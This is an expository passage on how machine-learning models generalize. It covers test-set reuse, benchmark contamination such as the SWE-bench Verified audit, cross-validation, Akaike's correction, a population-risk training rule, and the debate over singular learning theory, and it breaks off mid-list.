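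Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

- **The adaptivity gap** is the difference between a model's error on the old test set and its population error on the old distribution. Tuning on the test set produces this gap.
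- **The distribution gap** is the difference between its population errors on the old and the new distribution.
- **The sampling error** is the difference between its population error on the new distribution and its error on the new test set.

Sampling error is too small to explain the drops, since it is at most about one point on the new ImageNet set with 95% confidence. To separate the other two possible causes, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. If researchers had been fitting the old test images, later models, which had followed more rounds of tuning, should have lost most of their advantage over earlier models on the new images. But the ranking hardly changed, and the advantage grew. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

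"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concludes that repeated testing had done little harm and that its new test images were slightly harder. On a test set built from only the easiest candidate images, the models regained almost exactly their original ImageNet scores. The old test sets had ranked the models well, but their estimates of absolute accuracy were valid at best for one particular way of collecting photographs. A careful attempt to repeat the procedure produced a population loss more than ten points higher, which is a mild case of distribution shift.

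### Benchmarks in the training data

The image researchers had used test results to choose models but had not trained on the test images. A language model may have trained on the test itself, because benchmarks and their answers are on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which considers paraphrases and translations as well as exact copies, lists several ways this can happen: crawlers collect the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials discuss the solutions, and collections of practice questions include similar items. Some developers deliberately add test items to the training data. Filters that look for matching strings miss the paraphrases. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks spread so quickly through repositories and forums that developers struggle to keep them out of later training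 sets.

Memorised test answers can raise a model's score substantially. If a model could solve 60% of a benchmark unaided but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the items, it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70%. More test items would make the error bar smaller without reducing this bias.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a real bug and must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision.

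The tests were often wrong. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required details missing from the description, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for features outside the task. If none of the 82 is solvable from its description alone, a model without inside knowledge can score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

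Models had also memorized parts of the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number. On another task, GPT-5.2 recalled a project's release notes, which included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description omitted. The two faults reinforce each other, because a task with an unstated requirement rewards a model that has seen the answer. OpenAI did not estimate how many points the models owed to memory, so the audit shows that the scores are unreliable but does not provide corrected ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

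*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test for memorised items in base models, which are language models before any fine-tuning. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model then wrote out the complete question, any options and the reference answer, none of which was in its input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a typo in one solution. It also reproduced 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9.1%, zero and 0.8%.

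The researchers corrected the scores by marking every leaked item wrong. Over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This correction is too harsh as an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve items it has memorised. On OpenBookQA, only 14.6% of the items counted as not leaked for ERNIE, and its corrected score was 14.2%, so it answered about 97% of those items correctly. On GSM8K, it answered about 86% of the items counted as not leaked correctly, compared with 91% of the whole test. These figures are not clean estimates either, because the model may have trained on items that it did not recite. Although the experiment is strong evidence of exposure, it is weak evidence of how well the model would do on new questions.

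The same paper looks for similar signs in finished models that work as agents. On nine of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so on one. On 89 programming tasks with small changes to the requirements or the starting code, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The original tasks came from DeepSWE, a benchmark whose makers, according to Epoch AI, wrote the tasks from scratch to limit contamination. Some of the drop could be because the changed tasks are harder, as the new ImageNet images were.

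The obvious way to avoid contamination is to test on new text. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compares base models by how well they compress newly published text. The compressed length of a text is the model's total log loss on it, so this comes close to a direct estimate of the population loss. However, recent text can still be contaminated, because new pages can repeat old ones, and each month's text comes from a slightly different distribution. *Uncheatable Eval* also notes that contamination can inflate scores without changing the order of the models, so a contaminated benchmark may still be useful for ranking them.

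### Cross-validation

A developer with a trillion tokens can hold out a million with almost no effect on the model. In a medical study with 50 patients, holding out 20 leaves a much worse model, and holding out only five gives a very imprecise estimate. Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. It divides the n examples into K groups, trains K models that each omit one group, tests each model on the group it omitted, and averages the losses. When every group is a single example, the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

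Leave-one-out takes only a few lines for the three regression examples.

| Example left out | Slope fitted to the other two | Squared error on the example left out |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| (−1, −1) | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| (2, 3) | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The leave-one-out average is 1.40. The slope fitted to all three examples has a training loss of 0.778 and a population loss of 1.111, so leave-one-out overestimates the population loss on this sample.

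The justification is that i.i.d. examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. A model trained on all examples but the i-th, together with the i-th example, has the same joint distribution as a model trained on n − 1 draws together with a fresh draw. Hence

E[leave-one-out loss] = E[L(model trained on n − 1 examples)].

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) proves the general version, in which each model's training set leaves out any fixed number of examples. The result holds for every architecture, loss and optimiser.

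Cross-validation therefore estimates the average population loss of a training procedure on a slightly smaller sample. This differs from the population loss of the particular model trained on all n examples, which is usually the model people will use. In the regression problem, training on n examples gives an average population loss of 1 + 1/(n − 2), so a smaller sample raises the average. With ten examples the average is 1.125, but leave-one-out estimates the value for nine, 1.143, and five-fold cross-validation estimates the value for eight, 1.167. With three examples, leave-one-out estimates the value for two, which is infinite because two inputs can both be very close to zero. The result of 1.40 was a single moderate draw from a distribution with no finite mean.

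The training sets in K-fold cross-validation overlap, so the K results are not independent and their spread does not give a reliable standard error. If near-copies of a text fall into different groups, the examples are not independent draws from D, and the estimate is too low. Cross-validation estimates also become less reliable when developers use them to choose among many models. Leave-one-out cross-validation requires training n models, so it is impractical to apply directly to a large network.

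### Akaike's correction

In the 1970s, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate the average gap without any extra training. For a model with k parameters that minimises the log loss on n examples, the correction is

estimated population loss = training loss + k/n.

Multiplying by 2n gives the usual form of the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The derivation extends the lower bound in the first section by tracking both losses. For a single parameter with best value w*, let H be the curvature of the population loss at w* and J the variance of one example's gradient there.

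1. As before, the empirical surface has a random slope g at w*, and the average of g² is J/n. Its curvature is also about H, so its minimum is about |g|/H away from w* and lower by g²/(2H).
2. Moving the same distance raises the population loss by g²/(2H), since the population surface is flat at w* and has curvature H.
3. The average gap is the sum of the two changes, J/(Hn).

A model with k parameters has k directions, and each contributes one ratio J/H. If the loss is the log loss and the model class contains the true distribution, J equals H in every direction, so the ratios sum to k and the gap is k/n.

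The regression problem confirms this. With noise of variance 1, the log loss is half the squared error plus a constant, so the exact average gap is half the sum of 1/(n − 2) and 1/n. With 100 examples, the exact gap is 0.0101 and k/n is 0.0100. With three examples, the exact gap is 0.667, but k/n is only 0.333.

The k/n correction is valid only under restrictive conditions. Training must reach the minimum of the log loss without regularisation, the examples must be independent, and the number of examples n must be much larger than the number of parameters k. The true distribution must be in the model class or close to it, and the loss surface must curve upwards in every direction around the best parameter setting. Large neural networks violate most of these conditions. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images,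 which gives a correction of 33 nats, whereas guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. Flat directions in the loss surface also make J/H meaningless, a problem that a later criterion called WAIC addresses.

Even when the conditions hold, k/n is the average gap over many samples. It does not reveal whether one particular sample was lucky.

### Training on an estimate of the population loss

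All these methods measure a model after training. Litman and Guo apply the leave-one-out idea to each training step and derive a parameter update rule that needs no validation data.

For one parameter, let g₁, …, g_b be the gradients at the current setting on a batch of b fresh examples. Let μ be their mean and σ² their variance, computed by dividing by b.

1. Leave out example a and take a step of size η on the others. The parameter changes by −η times the average gradient of the other b − 1 examples.
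2. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on example a by η × g_a × (that average).
3. Average over all choices of a. The improvement is η/(b(b − 1)) times the sum of g_a × g_c over all ordered pairs of different examples.
4. The sum over all pairs, including each example with itself, is b²μ². The self-pairs account for b(μ² + σ²) of it. Subtracting them leaves b(b − 1)μ² − bσ².

The estimated improvement in the population loss is therefore

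η × (μ² − σ²/(b − 1)).

It is positive only if μ² > σ²/(b − 1). Otherwise, the rule leaves the parameter unchanged. If every parameter has its own step size, the total improvement is the sum of the parameters' individual improvements, so we can apply the rule to each parameter separately.

The quantity σ²/(b − 1) is the squared standard error of the mean gradient, so the rule moves a parameter only when its mean gradient is more than one standard error from zero. In ordinary training, the self-pairs count as progress because a step on an example lowers the loss on that example even if its gradient is pure noise. Excluding the self-pairs gives μ² − σ²/(b − 1), which is an unbiased estimate of the squared slope of the population loss.

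In the three regression examples, the gradients at the best slope, w = 2, are −2, 2 and 4. Their mean is 4/3, so noise would make ordinary gradient descent move the slope away from 2. The rule prevents this because μ² is 1.78, which is less than σ²/(b − 1), 3.11. Applied repeatedly to the same three examples, the rule blocks all movement between about 1.38 and 2.18, including some that would reduce the population loss. From a start at w = 0 with very small steps, the slope stops at 1.38, where the population loss is 1.39. Plain gradient descent would have continued to 5/3, where the population loss is 1.11.

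On a fresh batch, the ordinary gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, so to first order an ordinary step lowers the population loss on average. Skipping parameters typically gives up part of that gain, so the method's benefit has to come from keeping accumulated noise out of the parameters, or from limiting memorisation when training reuses data. A single batch is also a weak filter, because a parameter whose true slope is zero still passes about a third of the time. The practical algorithm modifies Adam and uses running averages over many batches, which requires storing one extra number per parameter. It also replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one.

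Litman and Guo compared it with AdamW, a standard version of Adam with weight decay, on tasks where ordinary training tends to memorise or fit noise. In one, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from a quarter of all the problems. In another, a network learned to solve an equation for a wave moving at constant speed from noisy measurements of the wave's initial shape. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on pairs of answers labelled to show which was better, with 30% of the labels swapped.

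| Task | Measure | AdamW | Population-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division modulo 97 | Steps to 95% held-out accuracy | 29,450 | 5,950 |
| Noisy differential equation | Steps to a relative error of 0.40 | 3,300 | 1,400 |
| Noisy differential equation | Lowest relative error | 0.309 | 0.249 |
| Preference tuning | Final accuracy on clean preferences | 56.6% | 64.1% |
| Preference tuning | Average drift in reward from the original model | 0.41 | 0.14 |

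These are substantial gains on small problems. For the differential equation, AdamW used the best of four learning rates. Part of the new method's advantage depended on a warm-up phase. Without it, the method needed 2,500 steps and its lowest error was 0.298, close to AdamW's. In preference tuning, both methods used the same settings, so the comparison does not show whether AdamW with smaller steps would also have drifted less. The rule trains without validation data, but Litman and Guo still needed held-out data to measure how well it worked.

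The paper describes the result as an exact population-risk objective from a single training run. However, the rule estimates only how fast the population loss would fall over one small step from the current parameters. It does not give the value of the loss at those parameters or show how the loss varies elsewhere. The estimate for any one batch can also be far off. In the regression example at w = 2, the estimate was −1.33, while the squared population slope is 0.

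The estimate is unbiased only when the batch is independent of the training history, as in one-pass training. In later epochs, the examples in a batch can agree because the model has fitted chance patterns they share. Litman and Guo bound the resulting error by a constant times the total variation distance between the distribution of fresh batches and the distribution of the next batch given the training history. If the history determines the next batch, that distance is close to its maximum of 1 and the bound is uninformative. The division experiment does not meet the independence condition because it reuses examples. Its training set contains only about 2,300 problems, and even the faster run took 5,950 steps. Its success is evidence that the rule works as regularisation on reused data, where the proof no longer guarantees that it measures the population loss.

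## Singular learning theory and the population loss

Akaike's correction fails when the loss surface has flat directions, and neural networks have many of them. Around 2000, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began to develop singular learning theory for such models. The theory uses the shape of the population loss near its lowest points to predict how well Bayesian learning will do with a finite sample. Researchers who apply the theory to real networks estimate that shape from the empirical loss. In 2026 they were still arguing about what the estimates measure.

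### Singular models

In a regular model, different parameter settings give different predictions, and every small change to the parameters has a first-order effect on the predictions. A model that violates either condition is singular. Statisticians check the second condition with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to small parameter changes. The matrix has an eigenvalue of zero if changing the parameters in some direction has no first-order effect on the predictions.

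The tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b is singular. If the target is zero instead of x, its population loss is a²b², which is zero along both axes. Around the point (1, 0) the surface is an ordinary straight valley. At the origin two valleys cross and every second derivative is zero, so no parabola approximates the surface there. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) therefore warn in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that two standard tools are unsuitable for neural networks, namely dividing by the determinant of the Hessian and the Laplace approximation, which replaces the surface around a minimum with a parabola.

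In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), Murfet agrees that the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks would be "a boring technical thing" on its own. The theory becomes interesting because different regions of parameter space have different flat directions, which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the probability that parameters drawn at random from a prior distribution have a population loss within ε of its lowest value, L(w₀). As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly as ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). When λ is small, the parameters within ε of the lowest loss occupy a large volume even for small ε. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery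 and Vaintrob, 2023) describes λ as "dimension-like" information about a learning problem.

The losses w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂² have different values of λ when both parameters are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The first is below ε inside a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The second is below ε in a cross-shaped region along the axes with area 4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2.

| Tolerance ε | Share of the square where w₁² + w₂² ≤ ε | Share of the square where w₁²w₂² ≤ ε |
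|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

Each hundredfold reduction in the tolerance divides the first share by 100. The first such reduction divides the second share by 5.9 and the next divides it by 7.1. With further reductions, this factor approaches 10, but only slowly because of the logarithm.

In a regular model with p parameters, each direction contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = p/2. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller.

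### From volume to predictions

A Bayesian learner does not pick one parameter setting. It weights each setting w by its prior density φ(w) times exp(−nL_n(w)), where the loss is the log loss, and averages the predictions of all settings with these weights. The normalised weights are the posterior distribution. The free energy is

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

and Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, describes working out its behaviour for large n as the theory's main task.

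Suppose first that L_n equals L. Relative to the best setting, a setting with an excess population loss well below 1/n keeps nearly all its weight, and one with an excess well above 1/n keeps almost none. The integral is therefore about exp(−nL(w₀)) times the volume at tolerance 1/n, which is roughly n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives nL(w₀) + λ log n. Watanabe proved the corresponding result for the real empirical loss:

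F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + (a term that stays bounded as n grows).

The whole number m is 1 for w₁² + w₂² and 2 for w₁²w₂², where the volume has a logarithmic factor.

The free energy also equals the total log loss of a Bayesian learner that predicts the examples one at a time, each from the ones before it. The expected loss on the next example is therefore the expected increase in free energy. As Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, uses this identity, the entropy of the data cancels and only the learner's excess remains. Since log(n + 1) − log n is about 1/n,

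expected population loss ≈ L(w₀) + λ/n.

For the one-parameter regression problem, λ is 1/2, so the excess λ/n is 0.0050 with 100 examples. Least squares has an excess of 0.0051 on the same log-loss scale. In any regular model with p parameters, λ/n equals p/(2n), which is half of Akaike's gap.

Most of the work in the proof goes into replacing L with L_n. In the regression problem, moving the slope by d from its best value of 2 raises the population loss by d². On the sample of three examples, the empirical loss changes by 2d² + (4/3)d. The second term comes from the noise in the sample, and its size is proportional to the square root of the excess population loss. In general, if K is the excess population loss at w, the random part of L_n(w) − L_n(w₀) is of order √(K/n). Most of the posterior lies where K is around 1/n, which makes K and the random part about equal in size. The randomness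 therefore shifts the posterior within the low-loss region, while the shape of the population loss still determines how fast that region shrinks as n grows.

The result requires independent examples, a bounded set of parameters, a prior that gives positive probability to the neighbourhood of w₀, and a loss that is analytic in the parameters (a power series describes it around every point). It also requires relatively finite variance, which means that the average squared difference between the losses at w and w₀ on one example is at most a constant times K. This last condition can fail when the true distribution lies outside the model class.

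The free energy also implies that the posterior can jump from one region of parameter space to another as the number of examples, n, grows. Suppose one region contains the best setting and has a learning coefficient of 50, while another has a population loss 0.01 higher and a learning coefficient of 10. The second region holds most of the posterior until 0.01n exceeds 40 log n, at about 43,000 examples. Watanabe calls such jumps phase transitions and regards them as characteristic of networks that learn their own features.

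### WAIC

The prediction L(w₀) + λ/n contains two unknowns. In 2010 Watanabe published a criterion that needs neither, the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC):

WAIC = T + V/n.

T is the training loss of the averaged predictor. V is the sum, over the training examples, of the variance of the log loss across the posterior. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, V is close to the number of parameters p, and WAIC agrees with Akaike's correction. In a singular model, V accounts for the flat directions. Averaged over samples, WAIC equals the expected population loss of the Bayesian predictor up to an error of order 1/n², under much the same assumptions as before.

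For a single sample it can mislead in a systematic way. Watanabe also proved that, up to smaller terms,

(population loss − L(w₀)) + (WAIC − L_n(w₀)) = 2λ/n.

WAIC tends to underestimate the population loss when a sample puts the learner's fit unusually far from the best one. Suppose the fitted slope in the regression problem with 100 examples is off by 0.2, which is two standard errors. The population loss is then about 0.020 above its minimum on the log-loss scale, while WAIC is about 0.010 below the empirical loss of the best slope. WAIC also requires draws from the posterior, which nobody can reliably obtain for a large network.

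### Estimating the coefficient around a trained network

Training produces one network, so researchers usually want a local learning coefficient, which counts only the volume near that network's parameters w*. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced the standard estimator in 2023.

1. Train the network and record its empirical loss, L_n(w*).
2. Starting from w*, take many small steps that follow the gradient of the empirical loss, with random noise added and a weak pull back towards w*. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Apart from the pull, it aims to visit each nearby setting w with a probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)).
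3. Average the empirical loss over the settings visited, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

The number β is the inverse temperature. Setting β = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior, but the usual choice is 1/log n, which lets the sampler move farther.

If the volume of settings with loss within ε of the minimum grows as ε^λ, the settings visited have an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), so multiplying that average by nβ gives the coefficient λ. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so a network with a coefficient of 100 would have an average excess loss of about 0.0014.

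That excess also sets the resolution of the measurement. Suppose the loss is w₁² + 0.000001w₂², with both parameters between −1 and 1. This model is regular, with a learning coefficient of exactly 1. Even with perfect sampling from the population loss, the estimator would return these values:

| nβ | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.75 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.00 |

At nβ = 1,000 the second direction is indistinguishable from a flat one. More data, or a lower temperature, makes its slight curvature visible.

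A higher temperature has the advantage of reducing the effect of the accidental part of the empirical surface on the sampling probabilities. At the typical excess loss of 1/(nβ), this effect is of order √β, so it fades as β goes to zero. Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove a result of this kind for covariances between quantities measured during sampling. If the relevant losses have relatively finite variance, the covariances computed from the empirical loss converge to those for the population loss as nβ grows without limit and β goes to zero. The choice β = 1/log n meets both requirements, but β goes to zero slowly, with √β equal to 0.27 for a million examples and 0.19 for a trillion.

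In practice, estimates can also be wrong because the sampler doesn't explore the neighbourhood properly or because training stopped before reaching a minimum. In the second case, the sampler can find losses lower than L_n(w*) and return a negative coefficient.

### Two idealisations

Singular learning theory involves two separate idealisations, which people sometimes conflate when they describe it as a theory of infinite data. The first is averaging the loss over all possible examples, which replaces the empirical loss L_n with the population loss L and removes the effect of the particular sample. The second is letting n grow without limit in the expansion of the free energy, which shrinks the tolerance 1/n until only the exact minimum matters.

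The loss w₁² + 0.000001w₂² can be a population loss, with no sampling noise, yet its learning coefficient of 1 appears only when nβ is far above a million. Even someone who knew the population loss exactly would be wrong to use this limiting coefficient to describe how a Bayesian learner behaves at a tolerance of one in a thousand.

### A network that learns zero

Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, argues that the second idealisation fails for networks of any realistic size. The example is a network with one normally distributed input, 128 hidden units, one output and no biases:

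f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x),

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. The target is zero for every input. If all the output weights a are zero, the network is right whatever the input weights b are. That leaves 128 of the 256 directions to constrain, so Vaintrob took the limiting coefficient to be 128/2 = 64.

To see when that limit would appear, Vaintrob writes the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which suit normally distributed inputs much as sine waves suit periodic signals. The population loss is the sum of the squared coefficients. For input weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficient of the k-th polynomial falls off roughly as exp(−π√k), and the even-numbered coefficients are zero because tanh is an odd function. A polynomial whose squared coefficient is far below 1/n has no noticeable effect on the posterior.

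With ten trillion examples, only about 45 components are large enough to matter. Each contributes at most 1/2, so the estimate should be no more than about 23. By the same count, reaching 64 would take roughly 7 × 10²¹ examples. The count suggests that the estimate grows with the square of log n at practical dataset sizes. Vaintrob ran a sampling experiment that agreed with this, but warned that sampling at low temperatures is "notoriously finicky".

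The true coefficient is much lower than 64. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on the theory, pointed this out in the comments, and Watanabe made the same correction by email. When all the input weights are small, the hidden units are nearly linear and nearly interchangeable, so their outputs can cancel in many more ways. The network's output is then close to zero if a₁b₁ + … + a₁₂₈b₁₂₈ is close to zero. There are further conditions on the sums of ab³, ab⁵ and so on, but each matters less than the one before.

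A rough calculation shows how much this lowers the exponent. Confining every input weight to a size of n^(−t) multiplies the volume by n^(−128t), which adds 128t to the exponent. The j-th condition then adds 1/2 − (2j − 1)t instead of 1/2, or nothing if that is negative. Together the conditions add about 1/(16t). The total, 128t + 1/(16t), is smallest at t = 0.022, where it equals 5.66. At that value of t, only about 11 conditions add to the exponent, instead of 128.

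The exact formula for H hidden units, which Watanabe cites from earlier work with Miki Aoyagi, is

λ = (H + r² + r) / (4r + 2),

where r is the largest whole number not above √H. With one hidden unit it gives 1/2, the same as w₁²w₂². With 128 it gives 5.65. (Watanabe's inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, whereas Vaintrob's follow a normal distribution.)

In Watanabe's paper, the expected excess loss is 64/n when training adjusts only the output weights and leaves the input weights at fixed random values. Training the input weights as well doubles the number of trained parameters but lowers the excess to 5.65/n. For a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the excess is about 500,000/n with fixed input weights and at most about 13,737/n with trained ones. These figures also assume a target of zero and far more examples than hidden units. They measure only the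 error from redundant parameters, which is the part that singularities reduce.

### What survives the correction

Vaintrob accepted the correction but thinks the basic problem remains. The problem is much less severe for this network. The count of Hermite components rules out a coefficient of 5.65 only below about three million examples, which is a small data set by current standards. That number is a lower bound, and convergence to the large-sample limit could be slow, since the optimal confinement n^(−0.022) shrinks the input weights by less than half even with a trillion examples. Wider networks also need more examples. With 10,000 hidden units, the coefficient is about 50, and the same count rules it out below roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ examples.

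Gerraty replied that this growth depends on the learning coefficient increasing with the width. A linear network with one input and one output computes (a₁b₁ + … + a_Hb_H)x. This function depends only on the sum, so the coefficient is 1/2 at every width, and widening the network does not raise the number of examples needed. Gerraty also pointed to a similar result for some ReLU networks. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks, so the argument applies to smooth non-linear units like tanh but not to every singular model.

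An earlier post by Vaintrob, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, gives a broader reason for doubt, which is that tiny changes can remove exact singularities. Changing w₁² to w₁² + 0.000001w₂² makes a singular model regular, and approximation errors in a real network can do the same. The post uses the example of a large weight matrix factored into two smaller ones. The theory gives a clean prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks they tend to decline gradually as a power law, with no gap. As n grows, smaller singular values begin to matter, so treating them as zero gives the wrong free energy.

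The post's other example is a network that learns modular addition. A mean-field theory, which treats each hidden unit's weights as a random draw from a common distribution, predicts the free energy and agrees with experiments. The leading term of the predicted free energy is an integral over that distribution and need not be rational, unlike a learning coefficient, which always is.

In a separate online discussion, a researcher who works on singular learning theory answered similar criticism. The researcher said that most of the theory's non-trivial mathematics accounts for the difference between L_n and L at finite n, and that the population loss is an idealised mean of a kind used throughout statistics. On this view, the surprising result is that the geometry of L governs learning from a finite sample. The researcher conceded that, although the expansion becomes more accurate as n grows,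 theory alone cannot guarantee its accuracy at a given n. But the same is true of other asymptotic expansions that scientists use successfully, and experiments can show where this one works.

A critic in that discussion said the crux was whether nL_n(w₀) and λ log n are really larger than the terms the expansion leaves out when a network has many parameters. They need not be. For w₁²w₂² and a million examples, λ log n is 6.9 and log log n is 2.6. The bounded term can be far larger, because although it stays bounded as n grows, it increases with the number of parameters. Suppose a regular model has a thousand directions with curvature of about 0.000001. At a million examples, they contribute about 6,900 to λ log n and about −6,900 to the bounded term. These contributions cancel, so the free energy is nearly what it would be if those directions were flat.

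The two camps are closer on what the estimator does. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet split the distribution of text or other sequences into patterns, or modes, of decreasing strength. They show that an estimated coefficient is insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the temperature. The estimate therefore describes the loss surface for a simplified data distribution that lacks the weak modes. This explains how an estimate can be stable even though the network has not reached a minimum of the true population loss. Vaintrob likes the paper but considers it a different idea, because it simplifies the data but still relies purely on the geometry of the loss surface.

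Vaintrob also accepts that the free energy of a low-loss region controls generalisation in Bayesian learning, and that the estimator measures the size of such regions at a chosen tolerance, but objects to calling the result a learning coefficient and attributing it to a singularity. Researchers can use the estimates to compare networks at the same n and β without settling this objection, but they need to settle it before using the estimates in λ/n to predict the loss at a much larger n, because the coefficient may change as n increases.

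### Bayesian sampling and gradient descent

Even where the expansion is accurate, it describes a learner that averages over the whole posterior, while engineers train a single network with gradient descent. The experiments on the volume hypothesis, which compared gradient descent with random sampling, gave conflicting results about how much this difference matters.

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* emphasises that the theorem about regions with a low coefficient concerns the Bayesian posterior in the limit of infinite data. In reply, Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, agreed that the post's alternative is closer to how people practise deep learning, and suggested retitling the post to say that the deep learning community is interested in something the theory does not currently provide.

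The defender in the online discussion claims only that singular learning theory shows that Bayesian learning with a very large model need not generalise badly, because the error depends on λ and not on the number of parameters. The defender accepts that the theory does not explain why stochastic gradient descent generalises in large networks. The defender expects the posterior probabilities of different regions to significantly influence the paths of gradient descent, but regards this as future work. Such a link would still not explain why the functions that networks favour suit real tasks, which is the question that the no-free-lunch theorems raise about any learner.

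There is some evidence that the estimates are meaningful for networks trained in the ordinary way. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's modular addition experiments, the estimated coefficient distinguished networks that had learned a general method from networks that had memorised the answers, and it tracked the complexity of the method learned. Both kinds of network can have a training loss near zero, so the shape of the empirical loss around a solution can provide information about the solution's population loss that the training loss alone does not.

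## What the population loss leaves out

If a model's developers knew its population loss L(w) exactly at every parameter setting w, they would not need held-out data or generalization guarantees to tell how well the model does on new draws from the data distribution D. They would still not know how well it does on the inputs that users send, or whether a low loss achieves what the developers want.

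Let L′(w) be the average loss on the inputs that the model meets in use. Let C(w) be the average cost of its behaviour on those inputs, as its designers would judge it, on the same scale as the loss. Then

C(w) = L_n(w) + [L(w) − L_n(w)] + [L′(w) − L(w)] + [C(w) − L′(w)].

The brackets contain three gaps: between the sample and the population, between the training distribution and the distribution in use, and between the loss and what the designers want. Knowing the population loss L(w) resolves only the first.

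A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data the model is used on. In the regression problem, the trained slope of 5/3 has a population loss of 1.111, and the best slope, 2, has a loss of 1. If the inputs in use are ten times as spread out, but y is still 2x plus noise, the loss at slope 5/3 rises to 100 × (1/3)² + 1 = 12.1, while the loss at slope 2 stays at 1. Someone who knew L would have chosen 2 and avoided this increase. But if the inputs stay the same and the relationship changes to y = 3x plus noise, the loss at slope 2 rises from 1 to 2, which could not have been predicted from L.

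### Rare inputs

A kind of prompt with probability one in a billion under D adds only a billionth of its loss to the average. If the designer has capped the loss at 15.4 nats per token, as in the earlier example with 50,000 tokens, these prompts add at most about 0.000000015 nats. A service that answers a billion prompts drawn from D each day would still receive about one of them a day. L(w) is also a single number, so even its exact value does not show which inputs the loss comes from.

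Prompts that are rare in training may be far more common in use, for instance because someone has discovered that they make the model misbehave. Suppose that no context is more than r times as probable in use as in training, and that the true next-token probabilities in each context stay the same. Because the KL divergence from the truth to the model is never negative, its average in use is at most r times its average in training. If r is 2, a model that predicts well in training also predicts well in use. If a one-in-a-billion prompt becomes one in a thousand, r is a million. To guarantee an average divergence below 0.1 nats in use, the model would then need an average below 0.0000001 nats in training. The largest models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested in one family were more than 0.1 nats per byte above the estimated floor.

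### Equal loss, different behaviour

A change that costs almost nothing on average can remove a whole ability. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prove this for in-context learning, in which a language model works out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. The construction has four steps:

1. Take a text distribution p for which an earlier theorem guarantees in-context learning. After enough examples, the most probable next token under p is the right answer.
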